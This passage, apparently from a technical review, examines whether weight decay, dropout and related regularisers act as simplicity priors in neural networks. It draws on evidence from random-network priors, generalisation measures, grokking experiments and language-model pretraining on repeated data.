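With a = 1 the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is equally likely. With a = 0.9, a single function of complexity 50 is 2⁴⁵ times as likely as one of complexity 100, yet the network is 32 times as likely to compute a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 50.

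In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the initial weights in ten-layer networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. The networks used tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. With a standard deviation of 1, the functions computed by random networks were spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but almost all the random networks computed complicated ones.

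Small weights keep tanh units in their nearly linear range. Large weights make the units act like switches, and stacked layers of switches can map similar inputs to quite different outputs. For this kind of network, a narrower Gaussian prior, which corresponds to a larger λ, therefore strengthens the simplicity prior.

For ReLU networks, the standard deviation of the weights hardly changed P(f). The reason is easiest to see in a network without biases, where multiplying every weight by 10 multiplies the output by a positive number and so leaves its sign the same. The prior over yes-or-no functions is therefore the same for every weight variance. It may strongly favour simple functions, but this is because of the architecture, not because the weights are small. Changing λ affects the result only through the fit to the training labels.

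### Random looped networks

If small norms are associated with short programs in Musat's looped transformers, random small weights might give something like Solomonoff's prior. Musat examined this for weights drawn independently in networks of growing size and found two cases.

- If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero.
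- If the expected number stays finite, almost every network never produces any output.

The second case arises because the non-zero weights are spread so thinly. Suppose a network has 100 million weights, of which 100 are non-zero on average, and 5,000 of the weights connect the internal state to the signal that triggers output. The chance that at least one of those 5,000 is non-zero is at most 0.5%, and without one the network produces no output.

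A prior defined directly on the smallest norm does not work either. Suppose it divides a function's probability by 1,000 for each non-zero weight in the smallest-norm network that computes it. A function of complexity K = 10,000 has about 750 such weights, so its prior weight is about 2^(−7,500). There are about 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such functions, so their total prior weight is about 2^(2,500), and this total keeps growing with K. Any other fixed factor also fails, because the number of non-zero weights grows as K / log₂ K, which is slower than K.

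Musat calls these findings preliminary. They concern networks of unlimited size, and they leave open whether random networks with ever more non-zero weights might still give a sensible prior over programs. The findings do show that the theorem about the network with the lowest penalty does not extend to the whole prior.

### Where training ends

Training has to fit the data, so the important question is which of the fitting functions it reaches. If every function that matches the training labels exactly counts as equally good, Bayes' rule makes each one's posterior probability proportional to its prior P(f). Gradient descent does not sample from this posterior, but Mingard and colleagues found that it reaches functions with roughly the same probabilities.

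The tanh networks started from 1,000 sets of random weights, trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, and were tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked one at random would be wrong on about half the unseen inputs. When the target function was simple, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 predicted unseen inputs much better than those with a standard deviation of 8. The networks with smaller initial weights usually found functions simpler than the target, while the others found more complicated ones. When the target was very complicated, both did badly.

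In a related test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 sampled solutions, all the solutions from the first group had a complexity below about 70, and all those from the second were above it.

The same pattern appeared in networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs, where larger initial weights and more layers increased the error on new images. Replacing a quarter or half of the digit labels with wrong ones narrowed the gap, as one would expect if the advantage came from a preference for simple functions. The training sets were small and the networks were plain and fully connected. The researchers claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, not the differences between good networks.

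Valle Pérez and colleagues turned the argument into a guarantee. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training labels, which is the marginal likelihood for this kind of data. With 95% confidence, the average error ε of a random fitting network obeys

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(40m)) / (m − 1)

If random weights fit 1,000 yes-or-no labels once in a million tries, the bound on the error is 2.4%. If every labelling were equally likely, the chance of fitting them would be 2^(−1,000) and the bound would be about 50%, no better than guessing. Applying the bound to gradient descent also requires assuming that training reaches the fitting weights about as evenly as random sampling does.

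### What weight decay adds

Networks with random weights are already biased toward simple functions, so weight decay can only strengthen that bias. Mingard measured the bias in networks that compute logical formulas. There are 65,536 possible functions of four inputs, and 100 million random networks computed all but 631 of them. The functions with the shortest formulas were usually the most common.

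The training experiments used networks with seven inputs. Weights could only be −1, 0 or 1, which rules out gradient descent, so the experiments used a random search that accepts or rejects small changes to the weights. The targets were parities, which are true when an odd number of the first k inputs are true. The shortest formula for a parity has k × 2^(k−1) literals (mentions of a variable), so its length grows quickly with k.

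| Parity of the first k inputs | Literals in the shortest formula | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | Learned | Perfect from 64 examples |
| k = 4 | 32 | Learned eventually | Learned better, with the shortest formula |
| k = 6 | 192 | Never better than chance | No real improvement |
| k = 7 | 448 | Never better than chance | No real improvement |

For k = 4 and 64 examples, the network reached 89% accuracy on unseen inputs without weight decay and 100% with it. With decay, its weights corresponded exactly to the eight clauses of the shortest formula. A search that always chose the shortest formula consistent with the data did only slightly better for k up to 4. For k = 7, more training data made the predictions worse, probably because changing any single input reverses the answer, so every example misleads a learner that gives similar answers to similar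 inputs.

Mingard explains the gain with an approximation in which weight decay multiplies each function's probability by about e^(−λ × length), where length is that of the function's shortest formula. The approximation is rough because it assumes that the smallest network for each function dominates the sum over all its networks, although typical networks have many more non-zero weights. At the λ of 0.01 used in the experiments, the factor for k = 4 would be 0.73, which looks too weak to explain the improvement. The measured gains are therefore better evidence than the approximation.

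These experiments show weight decay acting as a penalty on complexity in a setting where each weight has only three possible values and the penalty counts non-zero weights. Musat cites grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after memorising its training data, as one example of a similar effect in ordinary networks.

### Dropout and program length

Musat's theorem does not apply to dropout. Wager and colleagues analysed dropout as noise on a model's features, and Musat's paper mentions such noise only as one of several influences that tend to keep weight norms small.

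The same thing is also hard to prove for dropout's own penalty. With one hidden layer and squared error, copying hidden units lowers that penalty without changing the function. If the network can be arbitrarily wide, the lowest possible penalty is therefore zero for every function, so it cannot rank functions by complexity.

Jacot's pruning calculation comes closer, because it also deletes parts of the network at random and scales up the rest. If a is a connection's weight times its influence on the output, and every connection has the same chance of deletion, the expected squared error is proportional to Σ a². If the chances are instead chosen well for each connection, the error is proportional to (Σ a)². Splitting an effect of 4 into four effects of 1 lowers Σ a² from 16 to 4 but leaves (Σ a)² at 16. Noise of a single strength, as in ordinary dropout, therefore favours splitting an effect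 across copies. The version that leads to circuit size adjusts the noise to each connection, which removes this advantage. The calculation is a heuristic about pruning a finished network and does not describe what dropout training finds. The evidence on that is mostly experimental, such as Zhang and Xu's finding that hidden units line up.

### Simple in which language?

How complex parity is depends heavily on how complexity is measured. A one-line program can compute parity for any number of inputs by counting the true ones and checking whether the count is odd. A circuit can compute it by chaining "exactly one of these two" operations, each of which takes four gates. But a formula made of AND clauses joined by OR needs a separate clause for every combination with an odd number of true inputs.

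| Inputs | Gates in the chained circuit | Literals in the shortest formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 32 |
| 7 | 24 | 448 |
| 20 | 76 | 10,485,760 |

Musat's looped transformer and Mingard's network with one hidden layer both favour simple functions, but parity is simple for the first and about as complicated as possible for the second.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any prior can count as a simplicity prior, because one can design a code that gives short descriptions to whatever the prior makes probable. On that view, the claim that an L2 penalty is a simplicity prior is true but uninformative until someone specifies a code independently of the network.

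Their example is a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) modulo 19 fits just as well and gives f(0) = 9. Counting parameters does not settle the choice, because the straight lines and the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² both have two free coefficients and 361 members. The lines are the better choice only given a prior preference for them, and data from other problems cannot justify that preference without assuming another one.

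Kolmogorov complexity partly avoids this problem, because changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the function. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) builds on this property. The constant is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. It becomes negligible in a limit like Musat's, where K goes to infinity, but it need not be small in practice. If a translator takes 10,000 bits and the labels in a data set contain only 1,000, two languages can rank the candidate functions in very different orders.

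Other complexity measures have the same problem. Hinton and van Camp's description length depends on the prior that sender and receiver agree on, and the learning coefficient depends on the data distribution.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. Their ideal learner favours short programs that can look up everything already known, so a method counts as simple if a short command can fetch it from existing libraries and data. They prove that another predictor can beat this learner by more than a constant only if its code contains additional information about the data. The learner cannot be computed, so it serves as a standard of comparison. They see some evidence that neural networks have a similar preference, since wide networks favour functions that much narrower networks can also compute. But they consider it unsettled whether this preference extends to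 all short programs, and whether practical training minimises Jacot's norm.

A network's bias toward simple functions can also be wrong for a task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on work that traces this bias to ReLU activations, and learn the activation function during training as well. On several tasks, including some tabular and regression tasks, networks with learned activations favoured more complex functions and predicted better.

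## What happens to generalisation when the regularisers are changed

Experiments that add, remove or change the strength of regularisers can show whether they act as complexity penalties. Strengthening a complexity penalty should raise the training loss and, up to a point, lower the loss on new data. A regulariser that lowers both is helping optimisation, as weight decay does when a language model is trained on a single pass through its text. A higher training loss is only weak evidence of a complexity penalty, because noise or large optimiser steps can also keep a network from fitting its data closely.

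### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on data whose true labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels easily, even with the usual regularisers, but their predictions on new data were no better than chance. Networks trained on the true labels still generalised without the regularisers, though less well. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the error on new data.

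A penalty on the network's full complexity would have prevented it from memorising the random labels. Suppose the data set has 50,000 images in ten classes. Guessing at random gives a negative log-likelihood of 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000. Random labels cannot be compressed, so any valid code needs about 115,000 nats to describe a network that reproduces them all, and the total is then no shorter than with guessing. An L2 penalty with λ′ = 0.0005 added to the average loss corresponds to λ = 25 for the summed loss, so it reaches 115,000 only if the squared weights sum to 9,200. In a network with normalisation layers, training can keep the sum far below that, whatever function the network computes.

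*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) had already reported similar results for networks of increasing size trained without weight decay or dropout. The error on new data kept falling well beyond the size at which the networks fitted the training set perfectly, even after the researchers changed 5% of the labels at random. Weight decay, with its strength chosen on validation data, lowered the error slightly, and larger networks still did better than smaller ones.

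*Do deep nets really need weight decay and dropout?* (2018) reports that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, can match the gain from weight decay and dropout in convolutional networks. It argues that augmentation does not reduce what a network can fit, and concludes that the two regularisers may be unnecessary. They could still be acting as complexity penalties, though, because extra data and a penalty can have exactly the same effect. Hastie, for example, derived ridge regression by adding made-up observations to the data.

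### Norms as predictors of generalisation

If the size of the weights measured complexity, it should predict how well a network does on new data. There is theory that connects the two. A generalisation bound limits the error on new data to the training error plus a complexity term that shrinks as the training set grows. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro derived bounds from the norms of the weights in 2015. In 2017 Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved one whose main ingredient is

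(product of the layers' spectral norms) / margin

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the most it can stretch an input. The margin is the gap between the network's score for the right class and its highest score for any other class. Dividing the product of the layers' spectral norms by the margin corrects a fault of the sum of squared weights, which grows when the output layer is doubled even though the predicted classes stay the same. The ratio doesn't change, because the product and the margin both double.

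The product of the layers' spectral norms grows quickly with depth. Ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, give a product of 1,024. For 50,000 examples, inputs of length 1 and a margin of 1, the complexity term is then at least 1,024/√50,000, or 4.6, before any of the bound's other factors. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound would not limit it.

A bound can be too loose to guarantee anything and still rank networks correctly. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) review the evidence in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*. Bartlett and colleagues found that the product of spectral norms was correlated with a network's risk, but a later analysis showed that existing measures increased with hidden-layer width, so they could not explain why wide networks do well.

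Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and compared more than 40 complexity measures with the networks' performance on new data. Measures based on norms did poorly. Measures of flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights do, had the strongest positive correlation with generalisation.

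Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues then showed in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages over many networks had hidden some failures of generalisation measures. They evaluated 24 measures on two image data sets, with 1.6 million ranking comparisons. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings on one data set, photographs of house numbers, but none was robust across both. *Position* (2025) likewise calls many generalisation measures fragile.

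These results are evidence against using the weight norm to measure complexity, but not against using weight decay to reduce it. Even in linear regression, the value of the L2 term does not measure the model's effective degrees of freedom, though increasing its coefficient λ always lowers them.

### Geometric complexity

Dherin and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on the function and the data instead of the weights. Their geometric complexity is the average, over the training examples, of the squared slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs:

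(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

For classifiers, f is the vector of scores before the final conversion to probabilities. A ReLU unit that outputs 6x for positive x has a slope of 6 there and 0 elsewhere. If half the training inputs are positive, its geometric complexity is 18 (half of 6²), whether its weights are 1 and 6 or 2 and 3. Like a classical roughness penalty, the measure stays the same when different weights produce the same function. But it covers only the training points, so a function that jumps sharply between them can still have low geometric complexity.

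In a linear model the slopes are the coefficients, so an L2 penalty charges exactly for geometric complexity. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, it sets an upper limit. The slope at any input is a product of the weight matrices, with zeros in the rows of the inactive units. The size of a product cannot exceed the product of the sizes, and L numbers with a given sum have the largest product when they are equal. If the squared weights in L layers sum to S, it follows that

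geometric complexity ≤ (S/L)ᴸ

For the unit above, the squared slope at positive inputs is 36. The limit is 342 with weights of 1 and 6, 42 with weights of 2 and 3, and 36 with both weights at √6. The limit is loose in deep networks, where it allows ten layers whose squared weights sum to 20 to have a geometric complexity of up to 1,024.

Dherin and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, mainly using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They used plain stochastic gradient descent and changed one setting at a time.

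- Stronger L2 penalties, stronger penalties on the spectral norms and stronger penalties on the steepness of the loss all lowered geometric complexity, measured at the point of best test accuracy.
- Adding more wrong labels to the training set lowered it too.
- With no added penalty, higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered it and raised test accuracy, although every network reached zero training loss.
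- Adding geometric complexity itself to the loss lowered it and raised test accuracy.

In experiments with networks of increasing width, the test loss fell, rose and fell again as the number of parameters grew, a pattern known as double descent. Plotted against geometric complexity, the test loss was roughly U-shaped, the shape expected of a complexity measure in classical statistics.

The direct penalty gives the clearest evidence that lower geometric complexity improves predictions, because it acts on the measure itself. The L2 result is harder to interpret because ResNets normally include batch normalisation. With batch normalisation, an L2 penalty works by raising the effective learning rate, and a higher learning rate lowers geometric complexity on its own. The L2 penalty may therefore have produced smoother functions through the learning rate, not by penalising roughness. The main experiments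 did not include L1 penalties or dropout.

### Memorising first, generalising later

Grokking is a cleaner test of weight decay. According to *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), Power and colleagues introduced it in 2022 after training networks on small sets of arithmetic problems. In a typical task, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 97, and it trains on only some of the 9,409 possible pairs. It soon answers all the training pairs correctly but does badly on the rest. Much later, with no change to the data or settings, it starts to answer the unseen pairs correctly. Since the network already fits its training data by then, weight decay must be affecting which of the fitting functions it ends up with.

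*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight decay strengths, with a learning rate of 0.001.

| Decay strength λ′ | Runs that generalised | Average steps until they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 each | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
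| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | none |

Most of the delay between memorisation and generalisation is the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights. Decay alone multiplies the sum of squared weights by (1 − ηλ′)² at each step, so reducing the sum by a factor r takes about ln r / (2ηλ′) steps. At λ′ = 0.1, the sum fell from about 13,400 after memorisation to 1,900 after generalisation. The formula gives about 9,700 steps for this, and the observed delay was about 12,100. At λ′ = 1, the formula gives about 1,100 steps and the observed delay was about 1,000. At λ′ = 0.01, a similar reduction would take around 100,000 steps, and the weights in those runs had hardly shrunk, so the runs may have been too short.

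This is good evidence that weight decay can favour a general rule over a memorised table, with the training fit unchanged. It does not show that small weights make the rule general. In 2022 Liu, Michaud and Tegmark connected grokking to the weight norm, and *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes the resulting idea of a "Goldilocks zone" of norms in which networks generalise. The same paper reports later work in which weight decay was necessary but not sufficient for grokking. Kumar and colleagues instead describe grokking as the network's switch from adjusting the features it started with to building new ones.

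### Grokking under other penalties

Grokking does not depend on the sum of squared weights in particular, since other penalties can also produce it. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the pairs. The network grokked with an L1 penalty and with a penalty on the nuclear norm of the weight matrices, as it did with L2. Under the L1 penalty, the sum of squared weights increased during training even as the network generalised, so it was not a useful measure of the network's progress.

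They also proved a general result about gradient descent on a loss plus a small penalty, under a condition on the loss near the starting point. At first the loss gradient dominates, and the weights move to a nearby solution that fits the data. There the loss gradient is close to zero, so the penalty determines how the weights move next. After a further number of steps proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength), the weights are near the solution with the lowest penalty among those that fit. Whether that solution generalises depends on whether the penalty suits the task.

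In their linear experiment, the network had 30 measurements of a vector with 100 entries, only five of which were non-zero. With an L1 penalty of strength 0.00001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the network matched the measurements and then, after a long delay, recovered the vector. An L2 penalty does not suit this task and cannot recover the vector, because it leads to the shortest vector consistent with the measurements, and 30 random measurements capture on average only 30% of a 100-entry vector's squared length. When the network started from large weights, the L2 penalty did cause a sudden late drop in error, but the network still reached a wrong answer. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding".

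In Tibshirani's simulations, the lasso beat ridge regression when one predictor mattered and lost to it when they all did. Notsawo and colleagues report that depth can replace the penalty. Linear networks with extra layers recovered sparse vectors and low-rank matrices by gradient descent alone, whereas shallow ones needed an explicit penalty.

### Measuring complexity while a network groks

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tracked the complexity of networks during training by compressing them. Compressing the raw weights hardly works, because they are full of random detail left over from the starting values and the noise of training. The procedure therefore simplifies the network first:

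1. Round the weights to a grid, and replace each weight matrix with one of lower rank where that saves space.
2. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a set tolerance.
3. Compress the simplified weights with an ordinary file-compression program.
4. Repeat with other grids and ranks, and keep the smallest file.

The size of this file plus the fixed length of the program that unpacks it is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplified weights. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression.

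The networks were small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 113. A memorised table has a large description length. For addition, the training set had 20% of the 12,769 pairs, and listing its 2,554 answers takes about 12,100 nats, whereas the rule is short. The compressed size of the regularised networks rose as they memorised the training set and fell as they began to generalise. Without regularisation, it rose and stayed high, and the networks never generalised.

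The regularised networks in the main results had more than weight decay. DeMoss and colleagues also added noise to the weights, as Hinton and van Camp had, and a penalty on spectral entropy, which is low when a few singular values dominate a matrix. The combination gave smaller files than weight decay alone. Their explanation is that the information in a weight is about

ln(range / precision)

and weight decay limits only the range. For a weight between 0 and 1 stored to a precision of 0.001, this is 6.9 nats. Halving the range saves 0.7 nats, while coarsening the precision to 0.1 saves 4.6. A network can therefore keep small weights and still store a great deal in their fine detail.

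On the project's web page, DeMoss and colleagues give a simpler objection to the norm. A network whose weights are all 10 has a sum of squares 100 times that of a network whose weights are all 1, though both can be described in a few words. The norm therefore does not measure description length, but it may still be useful in practice, since training never produces such networks.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. First, the files were too large for the paper's bound to guarantee anything. Given the size of the training set for addition, a file would have to be smaller than about a kilobyte for the bound to show even that the error is below 100%. Second, the pattern depends on how complexity is measured. When the networks were simplified by rounding alone, the rise and fall did not appear for weight decay on addition and subtraction.

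Timing is a further problem for any claim that falling complexity causes generalisation. *Spectral Entropy Collapse* concludes from a control experiment with 30 runs and matched weight norms that the signal just before generalisation is a fall in the spectral entropy of internal representations, not a change in norm. But *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) finds that the rank of the representations finishes falling about 20,000 steps after generalisation begins, and that different measures can move in different directions around that point. A fall that comes after generalisation cannot have caused it, although a network may keep simplifying after it has found the rule.

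### Language models that reread their training text

Unlike arithmetic modulo a prime, natural language has no exact short rule. A more realistic test is to train a language model repeatedly on a limited amount of text, which leads to overfitting.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, the loss on new text eventually rose as they made more passes over the data, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one even after they had tuned the number of passes and the learning rate. They then tuned the weight decay as well.

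| Parameters | Best decay λ′ | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, performance improved with each increase in model size, even though the largest model had 140 times as many parameters as the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter would allow. A good complexity penalty should have this effect, because it stops extra parameters from doing harm.

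The best weight decay doubled each time the number of parameters doubled, up to 600 million. Ridge regression has a similar rule when the total squared size of the true coefficients is fixed. Adding coefficients then lowers the prior variance of each, so the best λ rises in proportion to their number. The similarity is only suggestive, because AdamW's decay does not correspond to a fixed prior and the search tried values a factor of two apart.

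Strong weight decay could also prevent memorisation through the optimiser, without any preference for simple functions. Under AdamW each weight is a moving average over about the last 1/(ηλ′) steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is 10,000 steps at λ′ = 0.1 but only about 310 at λ′ = 3.2. If a pass through the text takes more steps than that, a network with strong decay may have largely forgotten a passage before the passage appears again.

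Kim and colleagues also averaged the outputs of separately trained models. As they averaged more 300-million-parameter models, the predicted loss approached 3.34, below the 3.43 that a single model would approach with unlimited parameters. Training each model with less weight decay and more passes over the data lowered the limit to 3.27. Classical theory explains this well, because shrinkage adds bias to reduce variance, and averaging already reduces variance, so each model needs less shrinkage.

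They then trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight models, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage over the best regularised model of the same size. A network of that size could therefore compute a better function than the one found by training with weight decay.

### Decay and masking together

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on 100 million tokens. For an ordinary language model with 257 million parameters, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to a value tuned together with the learning rate and number of passes cut the validation loss from 3.88 to 3.42. The same decay cut the loss of a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in randomly masked words, from 3.60 to 3.48. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models use limited text better than ordinary ones, but much of that difference arose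 because the ordinary models were not regularised enough.

They then added masking to ordinary next-word training. Their method, masked-input regularisation, adds a second loss, computed on a copy of the text in which some tokens have been replaced at random by a mask:

loss on the text + strength × loss on the masked text

Adding masking to strong weight decay lowered the average validation loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. At 72 million parameters, the loss fell by about 0.006. Masking lowered the loss at every model size and with all five random seeds, and Xu and colleagues estimate that it helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

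The masked loss resembles dropout on the inputs, except that it removes whole tokens and keeps the clean loss. Xu and colleagues explain its effect with a toy model in which each sequence has a part that generalises and a part that only identifies that sequence. With ordinary training, the model can use the identifying part to memorise the next word, but masking makes that part unreliable. The result supports penalising fragile predictions more than it supports penalising complexity.

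Dropout hurt Liu, Bauer and Manning's models when they saw the training text only once, but it also becomes useful when the text is repeated. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 600-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens for 120 passes and averaged its accuracy on six standard tests.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
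| Ordinary training, λ′ = 0.1 | 46.8% |
| Ordinary training with randomly masked inputs | 48.0% |
| Diffusion language model | 48.1% |
| Ordinary training, λ′ = 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary training, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

The ordinary model's validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, or 28 passes through the training data. Dropout of 10% in the attention layers stopped the rise but did not significantly improve test results, and 50% dropout in the feed-forward layers was too much. These results suggest that the best amount of noise depends on how much overfitting there is to prevent, though the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

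### A fitted charge for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put a number on the overfitting itself. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over the same text, and fitted a formula for the loss on new text. The simplest version adds one term to the usual formula for fresh text:

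P × R × N/U

Here N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens, R the number of repeated passes after the first, and P a fitted constant.

The ratio N/U also appears in AIC, whose penalty of one unit per parameter comes to k/n per observation. But a coefficient of 1 would be far too large here. For Xu and colleagues' model, with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, AIC's penalty would be 2.6 nats per token, more than five times the improvement from stronger decay. In the best-fitting versions of the formula, the term also grows faster than in proportion to N/U and to R, unlike AIC's penalty.

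Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, which resembles the fall in effective degrees of freedom when λ rises in ridge regression. In a single pass over the data, however, strong decay gave a higher loss at every computing budget. With 250 million tokens, strong decay began to outperform the standard setting at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At 10¹⁹, the best configurations that the formula recommended had perplexities of 20.3 with strong decay and 23.1 with the standard setting.

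A complexity penalty should produce this trade-off, raising the loss on new text when there is little overfitting and lowering it when there is a lot. This is not conclusive, since the formula describes the loss on new text but not the mechanism behind it. The evidence from single-pass training also conflicts. Han and colleagues did best with a decay well above 0.1 at 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Lovelace and colleagues found 0.1 better than 1.0. The two groups trained different models, and Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed when they changed the decay. If decay acts through the learning rate in a single pass, such differences could easily change whether more decay helps or hurts.

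Generalisation also matters after further training, where the best weight decay can differ from the one that gives the lowest loss on new text. When Han and colleagues trained their models further on reasoning problems, a pretraining decay of 0.3 gave the best results at 140 tokens per parameter, although 0.1 had given the lowest loss beforehand. A classical penalty is meant to improve predictions for data from the same source, so it gives no reason to expect this difference.

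### Noise in place of a penalty

Kim and colleagues fixed the batch size, but Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tuned it together with the learning rate, decay and number of passes. Trained on a billion tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a validation loss of 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512. Batches of 16 were also worse than batches of 64.

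In the training curves, the large-batch model at first had a higher training loss because it had taken fewer steps. Its training loss later fell below that of the model with batches of 64, but its validation loss was worse. Optimisation can't explain that, and Min attributes it to the weaker random noise in large-batch gradients. The smallest batches also ended with a lower training loss and a higher validation loss than batches of 64, because the extra steps kept improving the fit to the training text but didn't help on new text.

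Weight decay mattered less when the batch size was near its best value. With batches of 64 sequences, a decay of 0.3 was best after one pass through the data and remained best to the end of training. With batches of 512, tuning the decay was important.

Other changes that vary the text or shrink the weights also helped more with large batches. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's best validation loss.

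| How the text repeats | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequences in the same batches | 3.011 | 3.205 |
| Same sequences, reshuffled into new batches | 2.977 | 3.124 |
| Documents joined into new sequences each pass | 2.971 | 3.064 |
| The same, with decay on a shared input and output word table | 2.946 | 3.030 |

Rearranging the documents gave an improvement of up to 0.14 with large batches, more than weight decay on the word table added. None of these rearrangements penalises the size of the weights or the complexity of the function. Weight decay, gradient noise and varied data can partly replace one another, so the best λ′ depends on how much the rest of the training recipe already prevents overfitting.
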